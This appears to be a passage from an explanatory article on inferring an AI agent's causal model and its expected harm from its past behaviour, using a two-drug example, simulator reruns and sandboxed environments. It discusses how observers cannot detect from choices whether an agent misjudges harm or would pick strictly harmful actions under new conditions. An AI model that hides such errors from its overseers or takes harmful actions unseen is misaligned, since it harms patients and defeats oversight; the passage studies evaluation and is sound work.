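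| **5** | High | On neither | On N only | On M only |
| **Recovery rate on M** | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| **Recovery rate on N** | | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| **Harm of N compared with M** | | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |

In familiar conditions, an AI with either model chooses N, so developers can't tell from its behaviour there which model it has. Once patients take the other medicine, an AI with model 1 still chooses N, while one with model 2 switches to M. If the AI has model 1 but model 2 is correct, it will keep prescribing N, and 60% of patients will fail to recover even though M would have cured them.

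Patients whose blood pressure was already normal make up 40% of the total. All of them recover on N and half recover on M, and the other medicine doesn't change this. Any share of the remaining 60% could recover on either N or M. The overall recovery rate could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 100% on N, and from 20% to 80% on M. N could be anywhere from 40 points worse to 80 points better, so the observer can't rule out either choice. By the same reasoning, the harm of N could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6.

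If more than two-thirds of patients had started with normal blood pressure, with the same recovery rates, N would be better in every model that fits the data. The observer could then be sure that the AI would not choose M. Data from several environments can also narrow the range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, no amount of data on its past behaviour can rule out any choice.

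The limits also widen if the assumptions are only roughly true. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the AI's internal model to be slightly wrong about familiar conditions, N could be anywhere from 55 points worse to 88 points better.

### What the agent's record reveals about harm

Bellot and colleagues also ask how much harm the agent expects its own actions to do, according to its internal model. In familiar conditions, the answer has the same limits as the harm in a drug trial. With recovery rates of 40% on M and 60% on N, the harm of N is between 0 and 0.4. (The published theorem has different limits, which apply to the share of patients who would recover on both drugs. If both drugs always worked, those limits would give a harm of 1 instead of 0. The proof cites *Probabilities of Causation*, which has the correct ones. The two versions happen to agree in this example.)

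Knowing patients' blood pressure narrows the range. Everyone with normal blood pressure recovers on N, so it harms none of them. Among the 60% with high blood pressure, a third recover on each drug, so N harms at most a third of them, or 20% of all patients. The harm is therefore between 0 and 0.2.

These limits apply to both the true harm and the agent's estimate of it, but the two can differ. An AI could correctly predict both recovery rates but wrongly calculate that N harms nobody. The developers couldn't detect this error from the AI's choices, because an AI that maximises recovery chooses N regardless of how much harm N does.

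The AI's choices may not show whether it tries to avoid harm. An AI that subtracts harm with a weight of 0.5 would score N at 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 and M at 0.4, so it would also choose N. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions would have to change for agents that avoid harm regardless of expected utility.

Ordinary outcome data can close only one of the two gaps in the developers' knowledge. A trial among patients taking the other medicine would show which drug now has the higher recovery rate, which could prevent the mistake of staying with N. But even a perfect trial in familiar conditions would show only that the harm of N is between 0 and 0.2.

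### Rerunning a simulation

The table of patient types is a very small simulator. Its programmer knows each patient's type and the result of each drug, so they can give N to a simulated patient, note the result, then restore the same patient and give M. Repeating this for all five types shows that N harms exactly one of them. In a larger simulation, the programmer can average over many random patients.

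The rerun has to use the same background factors. If the programmer draws a new patient for each drug, the calculation gives a harm of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 instead of 0.2.

This mistake can be easy to make. Suppose a driving simulator takes all its random numbers from one sequence, and turning left uses one more number than turning right. Every later event then gets a different number, so the rerun might have different weather as well as a different turn. Giving each source of chance, such as the weather, its own sequence avoids this.

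In cases like the stolen golf clubs, a simulator can measure both total and direct harm, but the programmer still has to decide which one is relevant to the question and which default action to use.

### Outside the simulator

A rerun gives the exact harm in the simulated world. That figure can be relied on for real patients only if the simulator's equations are right, and matching real outcome rates isn't enough to show that they are. Two simulators could both reproduce the survival rates for treatment 2 and still give different figures for harm, depending on which patients had the allergy.

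Simulators are more reliable for testing methods because researchers can hide the background factors, use outcomes alone to calculate the possible range of harm, and then check whether the true value lies within it. They can also change the equations without changing the outcome rates, to see whether an agent starts choosing strictly harmful actions, which is possible according to the theorem on outcome-based scores. These tests can reveal real weaknesses in an agent, but they can't rule out failures under equations that nobody tried.

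Sometimes the real environment is also a computer program. If an agent edits files on an isolated computer, its developers can restore the computer to its earlier state and try another action. The rerun measures harm in the real environment if they also restore every source of randomness. They can't do this once the agent has emailed someone, because they can't restore that person to an earlier state.

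When software shortens the list of labels a person chooses from, researchers can rerun the program on any old photograph to see whether it would have removed the right label, but they can't rerun the person's choice. Straitouri and colleagues therefore used a statistical model of how people choose from lists to estimate accuracy in their first dataset. Compared with real people's accuracy in the second dataset, the model's estimates were somewhat off but followed the same trend. They could check accuracy because it is an average. To check the model's prediction of how many people would be right alone but choose wrongly from a list containing the right label, they would need to know what the same person would do in both situations.
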